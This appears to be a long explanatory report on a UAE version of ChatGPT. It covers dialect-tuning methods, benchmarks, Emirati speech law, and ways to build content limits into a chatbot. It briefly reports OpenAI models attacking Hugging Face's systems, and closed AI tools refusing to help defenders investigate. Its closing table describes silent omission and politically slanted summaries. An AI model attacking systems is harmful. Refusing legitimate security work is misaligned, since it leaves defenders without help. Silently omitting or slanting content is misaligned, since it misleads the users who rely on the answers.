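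Amrani's question also bears on the political claim in Albergotti's story. The UAE's decision to go to OpenAI suggests that it mostly wanted ChatGPT's ability, or the product built around it. If the government had mainly wanted a chatbot that followed its political line, Jais or K2 would have been easier. G42 could fine-tune either of them to take any line, without an American company objecting or someone at OpenAI talking to a reporter. The UAE also profits as an investor when ministries use OpenAI's models. The government may still have asked for a political slant, but that is probably not why it chose ChatGPT.

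### G42's public support for open models

On 27 July 2026, G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by Nvidia that promotes open models for cyber security. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, called such models essential "alongside frontier closed models" (The National, 2026).

The alliance grew out of an incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Nvidia said that closed AI tools then blocked Hugging Face's investigation because they could not tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers to review more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. A government with only a closed chatbot could face the same problem, for instance if its security staff needed help with malicious code and the model refused.

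OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models the same weekend as G42's announcement, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), so the announcement was hardly a break with OpenAI. Joining an alliance takes little commitment, so G42's business is better evidence of what it wants. G42 worked on K2 Think, and Peng Xiao sits on MBZUAI's board. It also partners with Mistral, a French developer whose open-weight models feature in CIO&Leader's *G42 and Mistral AI unite to build next-gen AI platforms and infrastructures*. Core42's Compass service offers K2 Horizon to other companies' software, and Inception42 has a five-year agreement with OpenAI. G42 also owns data centres, so it can earn money whichever model a customer picks.

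The two strategies fit together well for G42, but less well for the people who build the national models. MBZUAI says it is training 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents. Those employees would be ideal users for K2, because its developers could learn from a steady supply of real government tasks and complaints in Arabic. If the federal government gives them ChatGPT instead, much of that experience will go to OpenAI and G42.

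## How could ChatGPT be tuned for Emirati Arabic?

Fluency in the local dialect is the least controversial feature reported for the UAE version. OpenAI has not published its method for adding it, but researchers have tuned smaller open models for neighbouring dialects, and their papers give a fairly good idea of the steps and of what can go wrong.

### Written and spoken Arabic

Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal written Arabic that all Arab countries share. People encounter it in schools, news and official documents, but nobody grows up speaking it. At home they speak dialects, which can differ greatly. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim et al., 2024) cites an estimate that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian.

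An exam question about whether people's traits change with age, which Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025), in *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, published in five dialects, gives two small examples of how Emirati Arabic differs from MSA:

| Emirati | MSA | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| شوي (*shwayy*) | قليلاً (*qalīlan*) | a little |
| مع كبر العمر (*maʿ kibar al-ʿumr*) | مع التقدم في العمر (*maʿ at-taqaddum fī al-ʿumr*) | with age |

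Much of the rest of the Saudi and Emirati translations is the same, but the Saudi translator used colloquial words for "only" and "women", while the Emirati translator kept the Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) words.

Emirati text for training is scarce because people speak the dialect far more than they write it, and much of what they do write is in private messages. The dialect also has no standard spelling, so the same word may appear in several forms in the training data. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of matching conversations in Modern Standard Arabic and 13 national dialects. The dialect half has fewer words in total but about 40 per cent more distinct ones (30,894 against 22,116), partly because the 13 countries use different words and partly because spelling varies. Emiratis also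 mix English into casual writing, and a program that sorts training text by language may discard such messages.

Researchers have studied Emirati Arabic less than bigger neighbouring dialects. CAMeL Tools, a standard program for identifying dialects, can match a text to any of 25 Arab cities, but none are in the UAE. *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026* (Gaber, Allam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Abu Dhabi's AI university entered a competition to generate dialect text. The team trained models on Egyptian, Moroccan, Palestinian, Saudi and Syrian Arabic, but not Emirati. Their best model for Saudi Arabic was Aya, not the Saudi-built ALLaM, so a developer cannot safely guess which model will suit a dialect.

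### How much dialect the model already has

As a person familiar with the technique described it to Albergotti, it depends on dialect the model learned in pre-training. Independent research makes that account plausible.

Robinson and colleagues tested nine models on eight dialects, including Kuwaiti and Saudi but not Emirati. The models were better at translating dialect into English than English into dialect. Their dialect was fluent when they used it, but most of the time they answered in Modern Standard Arabic. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian Arabic.

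Post-training was the likely cause. Pre-training text includes plenty of informal writing, while the answers that developers use in post-training tend to be formal. Cohere's Command-R models kept to the user's dialect better before post-training than after it. If the same is true of ChatGPT, tuning it for Emirati would partly mean reversing that effect. Including a few examples in the prompt also helped across dialects, so the easiest thing OpenAI could try is a system prompt with some good Emirati replies in it.

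More direct evidence comes from Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026), in *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in dialect and one in MSA, through two Arabic models, ALLaM and the Qatari model Fanar. They then averaged the difference between the two sets of activations:

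v = average of [h(dialect sentence) − h(MSA sentence)]

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, and v is a direction that leads from MSA towards the dialect. While the model was writing, they added some of v at each step:

new h = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the direction is applied. Applying it moved the model's answers from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) into dialect, even when the user had written in MSA. None of the model's weights changed, so it must already have been able to produce the dialect. About 4,000 sentence pairs were enough to find a stable direction, a tiny amount compared with the data used in pre-training.

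At higher values of α, ALLaM's answers became less coherent. In Moroccan Arabic, an automatic dialect score kept rising while the quality of the text fell, so tuning a model by that score alone could make its writing worse.

Elozeiri and colleagues used sentences from Doha and Riyadh for Gulf Arabic. OpenAI's models are much larger than ALLaM and Fanar and were probably trained on more Emirati text, but outsiders cannot check how much.

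### Collecting and checking the text

A developer can start by continuing a model's next-word training on raw sentences in the dialect. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (2026) describes a team that did this separately for each dialect. This training teaches the model vocabulary and word forms, but not how to answer a question in dialect. For that, the developer needs pairs of requests and answers.

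Barmandah (2025), in *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, used 5,466 synthetic instruction-response pairs, half in the Hijazi dialect of western Saudi Arabia and half in the Najdi dialect of the centre. Generating pairs with a model is quick, but a model that writes poor Emirati Arabic would produce poor training data, so a developer would want native speakers to check every batch.

Even human translators find Emirati Arabic difficult. Altakrori and colleagues commissioned translators, native-speaking reviewers and adjudicators for each dialect, and held two training sessions before the work began. Some of the Emirati translations still used Saudi words instead of more common local ones. In a first quality check, the Emirati text averaged 3.94 out of 5, the lowest of the five dialects, and it needed a second round of revision.

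The cost is small for a company like OpenAI. Al Kautsar and colleagues spent about $10,000 on 26 native speakers to produce 3,471 dialogues in both MSA and dialect. It is harder to find Emiratis who write the dialect well and can tell when a word is Saudi. G42 could probably help more with this than with training, since its government customer employs many native speakers and receives messages from residents every day. Neither company has said where the data would come from.

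### Supervised fine-tuning

With the pairs ready, the developer trains the model to reproduce each answer. This is supervised fine-tuning, and its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The request is x, and the desired answer consists of N tokens, y₁ to y_N. For each token, p is the probability the model assigns to it, given the request and the preceding tokens of the answer.

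Suppose the next word in an Emirati answer is شوي, and that it is a single token. A model that leans towards MSA might favour قليلاً and give شوي a probability of only 5 per cent. The loss for شوي is then −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. The training software adjusts the weights to make شوي a little more likely in that context. When its probability reaches 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69. After training on thousands of such answers, the model begins to use the dialect by default.

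Barmandah trained ALLaM this way, going through the data 15 times. A separate program, which sorts Arabic into MSA and four regional groups, judged the results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled Gulf Arabic | 48.0% | 84.2% |
| Average probability that an answer was MSA | 32.6% | 6.2% |
| Overlap between the model's answers (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.66 |

These figures are for a version trained with a tag before each request that names the dialect. Without the tag, the share labelled Gulf was 80.5 per cent. A tag would also be useful in a government chatbot, because the operator could use it to ask for Emirati or leave it out.

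The improvement is large, but the program has only one label for the whole Gulf, so it could not distinguish Saudi answers from Emirati ones. The UAE would be paying for that distinction. Native Saudi speakers also rated the answers' dialect less favorably than the program did, at about 3.4 out of 5. Another possible drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is that the tuned model's answers resembled one another much more. The five thousand synthetic examples probably contain a limited stock of phrases, which the model learned.

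### Preference training

Preference training shows a model which mistakes to avoid by giving it two answers to the same request, one better than the other. Fine-tuning on good answers alone doesn't do this. An Emirati reviewer might prefer a natural local reply to a stiff one in Modern Standard Arabic, or to one with a Saudi word in it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method for this. Its loss for one pair is:

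L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

The better answer is y_w and the worse one is y_l. π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability a frozen copy from before this stage assigns to it. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since this stage began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly a given change counts.

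The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with where it started. At the start, both fractions are 1, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, if the better answer becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.63. Comparing with the frozen copy also helps keep the model from straying too far from what it could already do.

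Abu Dhabi's Falcon-Arabic went through both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), according to Barmandah. DPO's formula isn't specific to dialect. Everything the model learns at this stage comes from which answer reviewers prefer in each pair, so if they chose answers for their political content, the model would learn those political preferences.

### Low-rank adapters and OpenAI's "new layers"

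Both kinds of training can adjust every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less because the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.

A model stores its weights in large grids called matrices. Take one with 4096 rows and 4096 columns:

4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers

The adapter is a pair of thin matrices, A with 16 rows and 4096 columns, and B with 4096 rows and 16 columns:

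(16 × 4096) + (4096 × 16) = 131,072 numbers

That is about 0.8 per cent of the original. Multiplying B by A gives a full 4096 by 4096 grid of changes, which the software scales and adds to the frozen matrix:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is 16 here, and α is a scaling number that the developer picks (unrelated to the steering strength above). A low rank limits how complicated the change can be. Barmandah used rank 32, which would double the adapter to 262,144 numbers for a matrix of this size. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* used adapters only in the attention layers, which relate each word to others in the text.

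An adapter would suit OpenAI's business because the company could run one main model for everybody and load a small file for its UAE customer and another for the next country.

It is also the closest match to Albergotti's loose phrase "new layers", and it fits the claim about using dialect samples from pre-training. An adapter this small probably couldn't teach the model a whole new dialect, but it could well be enough to shift the model towards one it has already learned. The steering experiments also suggest this, since adding a single direction was enough to change the dialect.

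### Tests that include Emirati

Researchers rarely test language models on Emirati Arabic separately. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 40 Arabic benchmarks and found few serious efforts to cover culture and dialect.

DialectalArabicMMLU, by Altakrori and colleagues, is one of the few benchmarks that include Emirati Arabic. It has 3,135 multiple-choice questions on 32 subjects, from anatomy to world religions, each available in five dialects, MSA and English. The researchers tested 19 open-weight models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters on these questions. They also asked the models to identify which variety of Arabic each question was in.

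| Version | Average accuracy | Variety correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | – |
| MSA | 51.9% | 60.2% |
| Emirati | 49.8% | 5.8% |
| Egyptian | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Saudi | 48.2% | 8.2% |
| Syrian | 46.6% | 15.4% |
| Moroccan | 45.0% | 25.2% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent in the first column and about 17 per cent in the second.

Models score higher on Emirati than on the other dialects, and only two points lower than on MSA. This doesn't show that they know Emirati well, because the translators were told to use MSA terms where these sounded natural, and exam questions are full of technical vocabulary. The Emirati questions share slightly more words with the MSA version than with the Saudi one. Someone asking a ministry about a late payment would use much less textbook language.

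The results in the second column are worse. The models identified Emirati less often than they would have by guessing, although they could answer questions in it. Telling them the dialect lowered their accuracy on the Emirati questions by 2.3 points on average. A system prompt that only tells a model to speak Emirati may therefore achieve little, at least with models of this size.

Al Kautsar and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on conversations that an OpenAI model had drafted and native speakers had revised and translated into their own dialects. GPT-5 had to choose the culturally appropriate next line from three options. Averaged over the 13 countries, it was right about as often in dialect (94.8 per cent) as in MSA (94.3 per cent). Google's much smaller Gemma 2 did worse in dialect, scoring 60.9 per cent compared with 67.1 per cent in MSA.

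On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5's translations from MSA into Emirati averaged 4.48, slightly below the 4.75 for its translations from Emirati into MSA. But GPT-5 also scored the translations, and across all countries it gave its own dialect translations an average of 4.53 and native speakers' translations 3.86. Its scoring was probably biased towards its own style, since it is hard to believe that GPT-5 writes these dialects so much better than native speakers. On a small sample, its marks for the fluency of its own Emirati differed from human marks by an average of 0.76 points, compared with 0.04 for its Lebanese.

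GPT-5 also had to continue conversations in dialect. In a conversation between two Emirati friends exchanging Eid greetings, it had one of them suggest visiting friends' houses after the Eid prayer. It wrote شو رايك for "what do you think?", where MSA has ما رأيك. Language-identification software labelled the reply Najdi, a Saudi dialect. By the strictest measure, every model, including GPT-5, scored zero for dialect accuracy for the UAE. The researchers attribute this to labels that do not correspond to countries, so the zero is not evidence of bad Emirati, but it lowers GPT-5's overall dialect accuracy, which they report as 45 per cent.

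The Alyah benchmark looks better suited to the UAE version. Altakrori and colleagues say it contains 1,173 examples from Emirati native speakers, covering idioms, greetings and etiquette.

### What the Saudi results add

The most recent evidence on an OpenAI model concerns Saudi Arabic. In August 2026, *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested three competitors and GPT-5.6, which belongs to the model family that OpenAI now runs on computers in the UAE. Saudi experts wrote the 31 questions in dialect, mostly about the meaning of local expressions. One is about a brother's request that literally reads "blue the grocery and come" and means "dash to the shop and come back".

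The experts fixed the points for a correct answer before they saw any model's reply. Human scorers then added up the points each reply earned and subtracted penalties for errors:

score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / maximum points

A reply that is badly wrong can therefore score below zero.

| Model | Average | Median | Worst answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1 | 58.3 | −21.2 | 114 |
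| GPT-5.6 | 52.6 | 61.5 | −44.8 | 103 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7 | 54.2 | −6.2 | 117 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7 | 55.2 | −24.2 | 132 |

GPT-5.6 had the best median but also gave the worst single answer, to a question about the *zubairiyya*, a traditional sandal. Of the 466 errors across all four models, 174 involved misleading or unclear framing, including the wrong tone, and only 52 were inventions. GPT-5.6 invented something six times and left out an important point 24 times. An official testing the chatbot might miss such errors because the answers read well.

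The scores are low partly by design, because the researchers rewrote or dropped any draft question that a model answered perfectly. So a score of 53 does not mean that GPT-5.6 misunderstands half of what Saudis say. The differences between the top three models mean little with only 31 questions. The researchers, who all work for the company Perle, have yet to report how closely the scorers agreed.

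Some of this probably applies to Emirati Arabic, which shares a good deal with Saudi dialects. Elozeiri and colleagues found that many of the same units in ALLaM and Fanar respond to the dialects of Doha and Riyadh, so training on one Gulf dialect may help with another. Given Barmandah's results, a few thousand good examples would likely also get a model to write in Emirati. If a frontier model struggles with Saudi idioms, it probably struggles with Emirati ones too, since the UAE is smaller and has less text online.

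But the Saudi scores don't measure how well a model handles Emirati Arabic. An expression from Jeddah may mean nothing in Abu Dhabi, and a model could handle every Saudi idiom in the test and still be unable to produce the Emirati equivalents. Training on Saudi text could even make a model's Emirati Arabic worse by making it more likely to use Saudi words.

### What tuning could make worse

The most likely failure is that ChatGPT drifts into Saudi Arabic. There is more Saudi text, the professional translators made the same mistake, and the usual software for checking a dialect either groups all Gulf dialects together or has no Emirati label. OpenAI could finish training with a chatbot that scores very well but sounds Saudi to the officials who ordered it, and only Emirati reviewers would reliably catch the problem.

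Tuning can also damage a model's existing skills. When Al Kautsar and colleagues fine-tuned three small multilingual models on their dialogues, the models became less reliable at answering in MSA when asked to. Llama 3.1 fell from 78.5 to 70.0 per cent, Qwen3 from 82.7 to 74.4, and Gemma 2 from 78.0 to 76.9. Each model became more accurate at answering in the right dialect, but by less than seven points. The damage would probably be smaller in a much larger model, but a ministry would notice it quickly because official letters are in MSA.

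A developer can test for this before release. The grammar and spelling questions by Zbib and colleagues would work for MSA, and their results show the kind of drop to look for. The Arabic model Yehia scored 74 per cent, while a version with extra supervised fine-tuning for reasoning scored 66, and its syntax score fell from 53 to 37 per cent. There were only 30 syntax questions, so that drop amounts to five answers and is weak evidence. English needs the same check. Developers often limit such losses by mixing some of the earlier kind of text into the new training data. If they use an adapter, they can also switch the dialect off when someone asks for a formal document.

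The UAE may not need ChatGPT to write much Emirati. A resident who types a question in Emirati needs the chatbot to understand it, but a reply in plain Modern Standard Arabic would be correct, if a little stiff. GPT-5 already seemed to understand Emirati well in the 2026 dialogue tests. Writing it convincingly is harder, and mistakes embarrass a government more than formality does.

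## What speech does Emirati law restrict?

Albergotti's sources said OpenAI and G42 would tune the UAE version to the country's dialect and speech restrictions. Most of those restrictions are in three federal laws, and the government's legal portal, UAE Legislation, publishes English translations of all three.

The cybercrime law, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021), covers what people post or send online. The penal code, UAE Legislation's *Federal Law by Decree No. (31) of 2021* (2021), covers speech in any medium. The media law, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* (2023), sets standards for content that reaches the public. Breaking the cybercrime law or the penal code is a crime. Regulators enforce the media law with fines, closures and the loss of licences.

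Two of the laws have changed since. A 2024 decree amended Article 21 of the cybercrime law, which covers terrorist groups, according to HAS Law Firm's *Combating rumors and cybercrimes*. Aletihad described changes to the penal code in December 2025 that dealt with suspended sentences and sexual offences against minors. Its Arabic edition reported a further amendment on 8 October 2026, probably the one decriminalising attempted suicide that is described in TAG 91.1's *UAE amends provisions of Crimes and Penalties Law*. None of these changes seems to concern insults to the state, religion or foreign countries, so the articles below are probably unchanged.

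### The main offences

Fines are in dirhams (AED), worth about 27 US cents each.

| Speech | Provision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mocking or insulting the president | Penal code, Art. 183 | 15 to 25 years in prison and a fine |
| Mocking or insulting the state, its institutions, founding leaders, flag or national symbols | Penal code, Art. 184 | Up to 5 years and at least AED 500,000 |
| Publishing material online to mock them or damage their reputation | Cybercrime law, Art. 25 | Up to 5 years and up to AED 500,000 |
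| Publishing ideas online that promote overthrowing the government or protest against the system's basic principles | Cybercrime law, Art. 20 | Life in prison |
| Calling online for a demonstration without a permit | Cybercrime law, Art. 26 | Prison, a fine of AED 200,000 to 1 million, or both |
| Spreading false news, or rumours and reports that contradict official announcements | Cybercrime law, Art. 52 | At least 1 year and at least AED 100,000 |
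| Publishing material online that offends a foreign country | Cybercrime law, Art. 28 | At least 6 months, a fine of AED 100,000 to 500,000, or both |
| Offending Islam's sacred beliefs online, insulting a recognised monotheistic religion, or promoting sin | Cybercrime law, Art. 37 | Prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 1 million, or both |

When two laws cover the same act, the cybercrime law allows the heavier penalty to apply. Someone who mocks the flag online could therefore face a fine of at least AED 500,000 under the penal code, even though the cybercrime law's maximum fine is AED 500,000.

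### Criticism of the government and its rulers

Emirati law punishes mockery, insult and damage to "reputation" or "dignity" without defining these terms. No article explicitly bans criticism of the government, but if an Emirati writes that a ministry handles complaints badly, one reader might see a suggestion and another might see damage to an institution's reputation.

Truth may not be a defence under the articles on insulting the president and the state, or under Article 25 of the cybercrime law. Those articles lack the protection that Article 428 of the penal code gives, in ordinary libel cases, to a person who proves what they said about a public servant's work.

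Article 9 extends the protection for the president to the vice-president, the rulers of the seven emirates, and their crown princes and deputies. On a plain reading, that includes G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, so a joke about him could carry at least 15 years in prison.

Article 52 of the cybercrime law is probably the hardest for a chatbot to follow. It covers false news and "rumors or reports contrary to what has been announced officially". At least in the English text, an accurate report could break the law if the official announcement was wrong. The minimum penalty rises to two years in prison and a fine of AED 200,000 if the report turns public opinion against the authorities or if someone spreads it during an emergency.

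The law defines "illegal content" more broadly still, to include anything that would reduce public confidence in how a government body does its job. A well-sourced article about a failing hospital could fit this definition. Publishing such content is not automatically a crime, but the authorities can order its removal.

### Foreign relations

Article 28 does not define offending a foreign country, and only the attorney general can bring a case, so the government controls which countries it protects and when. The penal code has a harsher provision, Article 174, for deliberate acts against a foreign country that harm political relations or expose the UAE's people or interests to revenge. Anyone who commits this offence through speech, writing or information technology faces at least five years in prison.

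The media law is even stricter, requiring people who work in media to avoid anything that "might harm" foreign relations and to respect the state's policy at home and abroad. Even an accurate chatbot summary of a report criticising a friendly government's prisons would have trouble meeting that standard.

### Religion

The maximum penalty in Article 37 rises to seven years in prison for insulting God or the prophets, opposing Islam or preaching another religion. Article 370 of the penal code sets a prison term of up to five years for anyone who "raises doubts" about Islam's basic principles.

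UAE Legislation's *Federal Law by Decree of 2023* (2023), a separate decree on discrimination and extremism, overlaps with these articles. It does not allow freedom of expression as a defence to blasphemy. Blasphemy carries at least one year in prison and a fine of AED 250,000 to 1 million, according to Legal 500's *UAE Introduces New Laws Against Religious Defamation and Extremism*.

Article 37 has no exception for academic or historical discussion. If a student asked why some philosophers reject the existence of God, a good answer would presumably have to state their arguments. The answer would be safest if it attributed each argument and endorsed none, but it might still violate the article.

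### LGBTQ+ content

The speech provisions in the three laws do not mention homosexuality or gender identity. Article 409 of the penal code criminalises some consensual sex between adults, including sex between men, and sets a minimum sentence of six months in prison, but prosecutors can act only if a husband or guardian complains. The article concerns conduct, so talking about gay people does not break it.

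Any restriction on speech has to come from broader rules. Article 34 of the cybercrime law bans online material that violates "public morals", punishable by prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 500,000, or both. Article 37 bans promoting or condoning sin. The media law also bars publishers from offending society's prevailing values. An Emirati court could apply any of these rules to a post celebrating a gay wedding.

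The law's broad terms would have to be stretched to cover a plain answer about which countries allow same-sex marriage. A company might still block that answer because nothing in the law clearly protects it. Sherwood's claim of a ban on LGBTQ+ content is therefore more definite than the law itself. Depending on how officials read the terms, a chatbot might refuse to discuss the subject at all, or might only avoid taking a favourable view of it.

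### The media law and its fines

Article 17 of the media law lists 15 standards, which cover the matters above as well as privacy, national heritage and the economy. The cabinet can add more. Gulf News' *From respecting religion to avoiding fake news* listed 20 after the regulator spelled them out. The standards apply to social media as well as broadcasting, according to Al Tamimi's *Media Law and Advertising Standards in the UAE* (2025).

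A business or person that breaks a content standard can be fined AED 1,000 to 1 million, or up to 2 million for a repeat violation. The regulator can also close a media company for six months at a time. In 2025 the cabinet issued what Clyde & Co's *A comprehensive regulatory framework for media content violations* (2025) describes as the first detailed scale of penalties for these violations.

Lawyers give different maximum fines for that scale. Reed Smith's *Expanded Regulatory Framework for the UAE Media Sector* gives a maximum of AED 500,000. Elhais's *New penalties imposed in case of violations by media companies* lists fines for offending religion of AED 100,000 for a first violation and up to AED 1 million for a repeat. These figures may be consistent, because UAE Legislation's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025) doubles listed fines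 for violations repeated within a year and lets the regulator set penalties for content violations according to their gravity.

The media law provides only for administrative penalties, but under Article 19 of the cybercrime law, a person who runs a website or account and posts content that breaks the media standards can go to prison for up to a year. Those standards include respecting the state's policy.

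### AI-generated images and bots

On 29 September 2026 the National Media Authority warned people not to use AI to make images or videos of national symbols or public figures without official approval. Ata reported in *Using AI to create images of public figures?* that the authority posted the warning on X and based it on the existing content standards. Article 17 mentions neither AI nor prior approval, so the warning is best read as the regulator's interpretation of broader rules.

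The warning applies whether or not the image is insulting or misleading, so even a flattering portrait of the president would apparently need permission. An image generator could fairly easily follow this for Emirati leaders by refusing requests that name them, but the warning, as reported, does not define "public figures", which could include footballers and singers.

Article 44 of the cybercrime law also makes it a crime to alter a photo or recording to defame or insult someone. The penalty is at least one year in prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 500,000, or both. Article 54 punishes anyone who creates or modifies an "electronic robot" to spread false news in the UAE. The law defines these robots broadly, as programs that run automated tasks, so ChatGPT probably qualifies. But a developer whose chatbot only makes mistakes lacks the required intent.

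### Users, publishers and companies

Most of these offences require publishing or spreading something, so a person who types a question into a chatbot is at less risk than one who posts the answer. An Emirati who asks ChatGPT for a joke about a ruler and shares it would not be excused because ChatGPT wrote it. Article 52 also covers people who only pass on a false report.

Asking a question in private can still carry legal risk. Article 37 refers to using a network to offend religion and does not mention an audience. The penal code makes offending Islam a crime even in private, with a higher penalty if it happens in public. Article 22 of the cybercrime law forbids giving any organisation unauthorised information that would harm the state's interests or reputation, so it could also apply to a civil servant who pastes an unpublished report into a chatbot.

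Under Article 53, the company running the chatbot, like anyone who stores or makes available illegal content, can be fined AED 300,000 to 1 million if it fails to remove that content by the deadline in an official order. This helps a service that produces millions of answers, because liability under the article starts when the company ignores the order. A manager can be personally liable under Article 58 if they knew about an offence and their neglect contributed to it.

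The time for arguing with an order is short:

1. The company has three working days to object after learning of the order.
2. The authority has a week to decide, and silence counts as a rejection.
3. The company then has a week to appeal to a federal court in Abu Dhabi.
4. The court hears the appeal in private and gives a final decision within seven days.

Under Article 64, a contract or code of conduct is no excuse for ignoring an order, so OpenAI could not defend itself by citing its own published rules. The attorney general can also block a foreign website, and the law applies to some acts committed abroad, including those that affect the UAE's security or interests. Running ChatGPT from California would not exempt it from the law, though collecting a fine there might be difficult.

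These procedures suit posts better than chatbots, because deleting one ChatGPT answer does not stop the model from writing something similar for the next user. To comply reliably, the company would have to change what the chatbot can say, which is a much broader intervention than removing a page.

It is less clear whether the media law applies to a chatbot. The law covers "any modern or future technology" that may become part of the media sector, but excludes private correspondence. A chatbot's answer somewhat resembles correspondence because only one person sees it, but a ministry that offers the chatbot to every resident is more like a publisher. Government platforms are exempt from the usual digital media licence but not from the content standards, so a public-facing UAE version could still have to follow those standards.

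Companies also have new duties towards children. Clyde & Co's *UAE issues landmark Child Digital Safety Law* (2026) describes a decree that protects minors from harmful content online and requires compliance by January 2027.

### How the authorities enforce the rules

The best-known case is that of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati engineer and human rights campaigner. Police arrested him in March 2017 over his social media posts. In May 2018 a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced him to ten years in prison for insulting the state and its symbols and publishing false information, and the Federal Supreme Court upheld the sentence that December. Prosecutors used the 2012 cybercrime law, which the current law replaced.

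Mansoor was still in prison when he became a defendant in a mass trial that began in December 2023. On 10 July 2024 the court sentenced 43 people to life in prison and ten others to shorter terms. Mansoor reportedly received another 15 years. The main charge was setting up a terrorist organisation, so the trial concerned association more than particular posts, but human rights groups saw it as punishment for peaceful dissent.

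The war with Iran brought new warnings in 2026. Lexis (2026) reported in March that Attorney General Hamid Saif Al Shamsi had warned residents not to photograph or share images of accident sites or damage from falling debris. He said such images could cause panic or give a distorted impression of the country's safety. The warning covered genuine photographs as well as fakes. Article 175 of the penal code allows the death penalty for spreading some kinds of false news in wartime, including news that causes panic or weakens morale.

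Warnings about everyday insults are also common. In October 2026, a public campaign reminded people that online insults and defamation can lead to jail and a fine of up to AED 500,000, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE warns online insults and defamation can lead to fines* (2026). Abu Dhabi's judicial department gave a similar reminder about mocking the state, according to Rasheed's *UAE clarifies harsh penalties for insulting state reputation and institutions*. Such campaigns probably make people censor themselves, which would reduce the number of cases that reach court.

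Foreigners, who make up most of the UAE's population, also risk deportation for political speech. The cybercrime law classes most of its political speech offences, including mocking the state and spreading false news, as crimes against state security, and the penal code requires the deportation of any foreigner convicted of such a crime. Prosecutors can settle some charges for a payment before the case goes to court, including mocking the state, but the penal code's settlement article does not cover insulting the president.

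Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, gave the UAE 30 out of 100 for internet freedom in its 2024 report and called it "not free". That report is no longer the latest and predates the war.

The government says in *Law on combatting rumours and cybercrimes*, a page on its u.ae website, that the cybercrime law is meant to fight fraud, protect privacy and government systems, and stop fake news. Much of the law does deal with hacking, extortion and theft, and many countries have similar provisions. These aims justify Articles 25 and 52 less well, because those articles can protect officials from embarrassment even when nobody has lied.

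### Illegal speech and unwelcome speech

A chatbot adapted to Emirati law would not necessarily behave like one adapted to the government's preferences. These examples show where the two differ:

| A chatbot's answer | Position in the UAE |
|---|---|
| A joke insulting the president | Illegal |
| A call to join an unlicensed protest | Illegal |
| A report of missile damage that contradicts an official statement | Illegal on the wording of Article 52 |
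| An AI portrait of a ruler made without approval | A breach of media standards, according to the regulator |
| A factual summary of foreign criticism of the 2024 trial | Unclear; officials could say it damages the state's reputation |
| A neutral comparison of monarchy and elected government | No clear ban, but advocating a change of system could be a serious crime |
| "Persian Gulf" instead of the official "Arabian Gulf" | Unwelcome; none of the three laws mentions the name |

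The media law blurs the distinction between illegal and unwelcome speech by turning some government preferences into legal standards. An editorial against the UAE's foreign policy might not break the criminal provisions on insults but still fail to "respect" that policy, as the media law requires. If a chatbot's answers count as media content, many unwelcome opinions could lead to fines.

Even so, these laws mainly prohibit speech rather than compel it. None of the articles above requires a chatbot to praise the monarchy or defend its policies. A chatbot could refuse to joke about the president in order to comply with the law, but a one-sided answer in favour of hereditary rule would go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI has promised to tell users when it omits content for legal reasons, which would cover the refusal but not necessarily the one-sided answer.

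## How can content limits or a political line be built into a chatbot?

Developers can make a chatbot withhold content or favour a government in five main ways: a system prompt, fine-tuning on chosen answers, a content filter, control over which documents it can search, and rules that depend on the user's location. OpenAI officials called the UAE version fine-tuned, but the company has not said how it would apply any content limits.

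An invented request shows how the methods differ. An official at an Emirati ministry asks the chatbot to summarise a foreign group's new human rights report on the UAE. The report calls the mass trial of 2024 unfair, says the authorities use the cybercrime law to jail critics, and finds that some employers keep migrant workers' passports. It also praises a new rule on paying wages. The official might get any of these replies:

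| Reply | What the official reads |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that request." |
| Notified omission | A summary of the findings on workers, with a note that the chatbot left out material about a court case for legal reasons |
| Silent omission | The same summary without the note |
| Slanted summary | All four points, with the wage rule first and the trial described mainly as a terrorism case |

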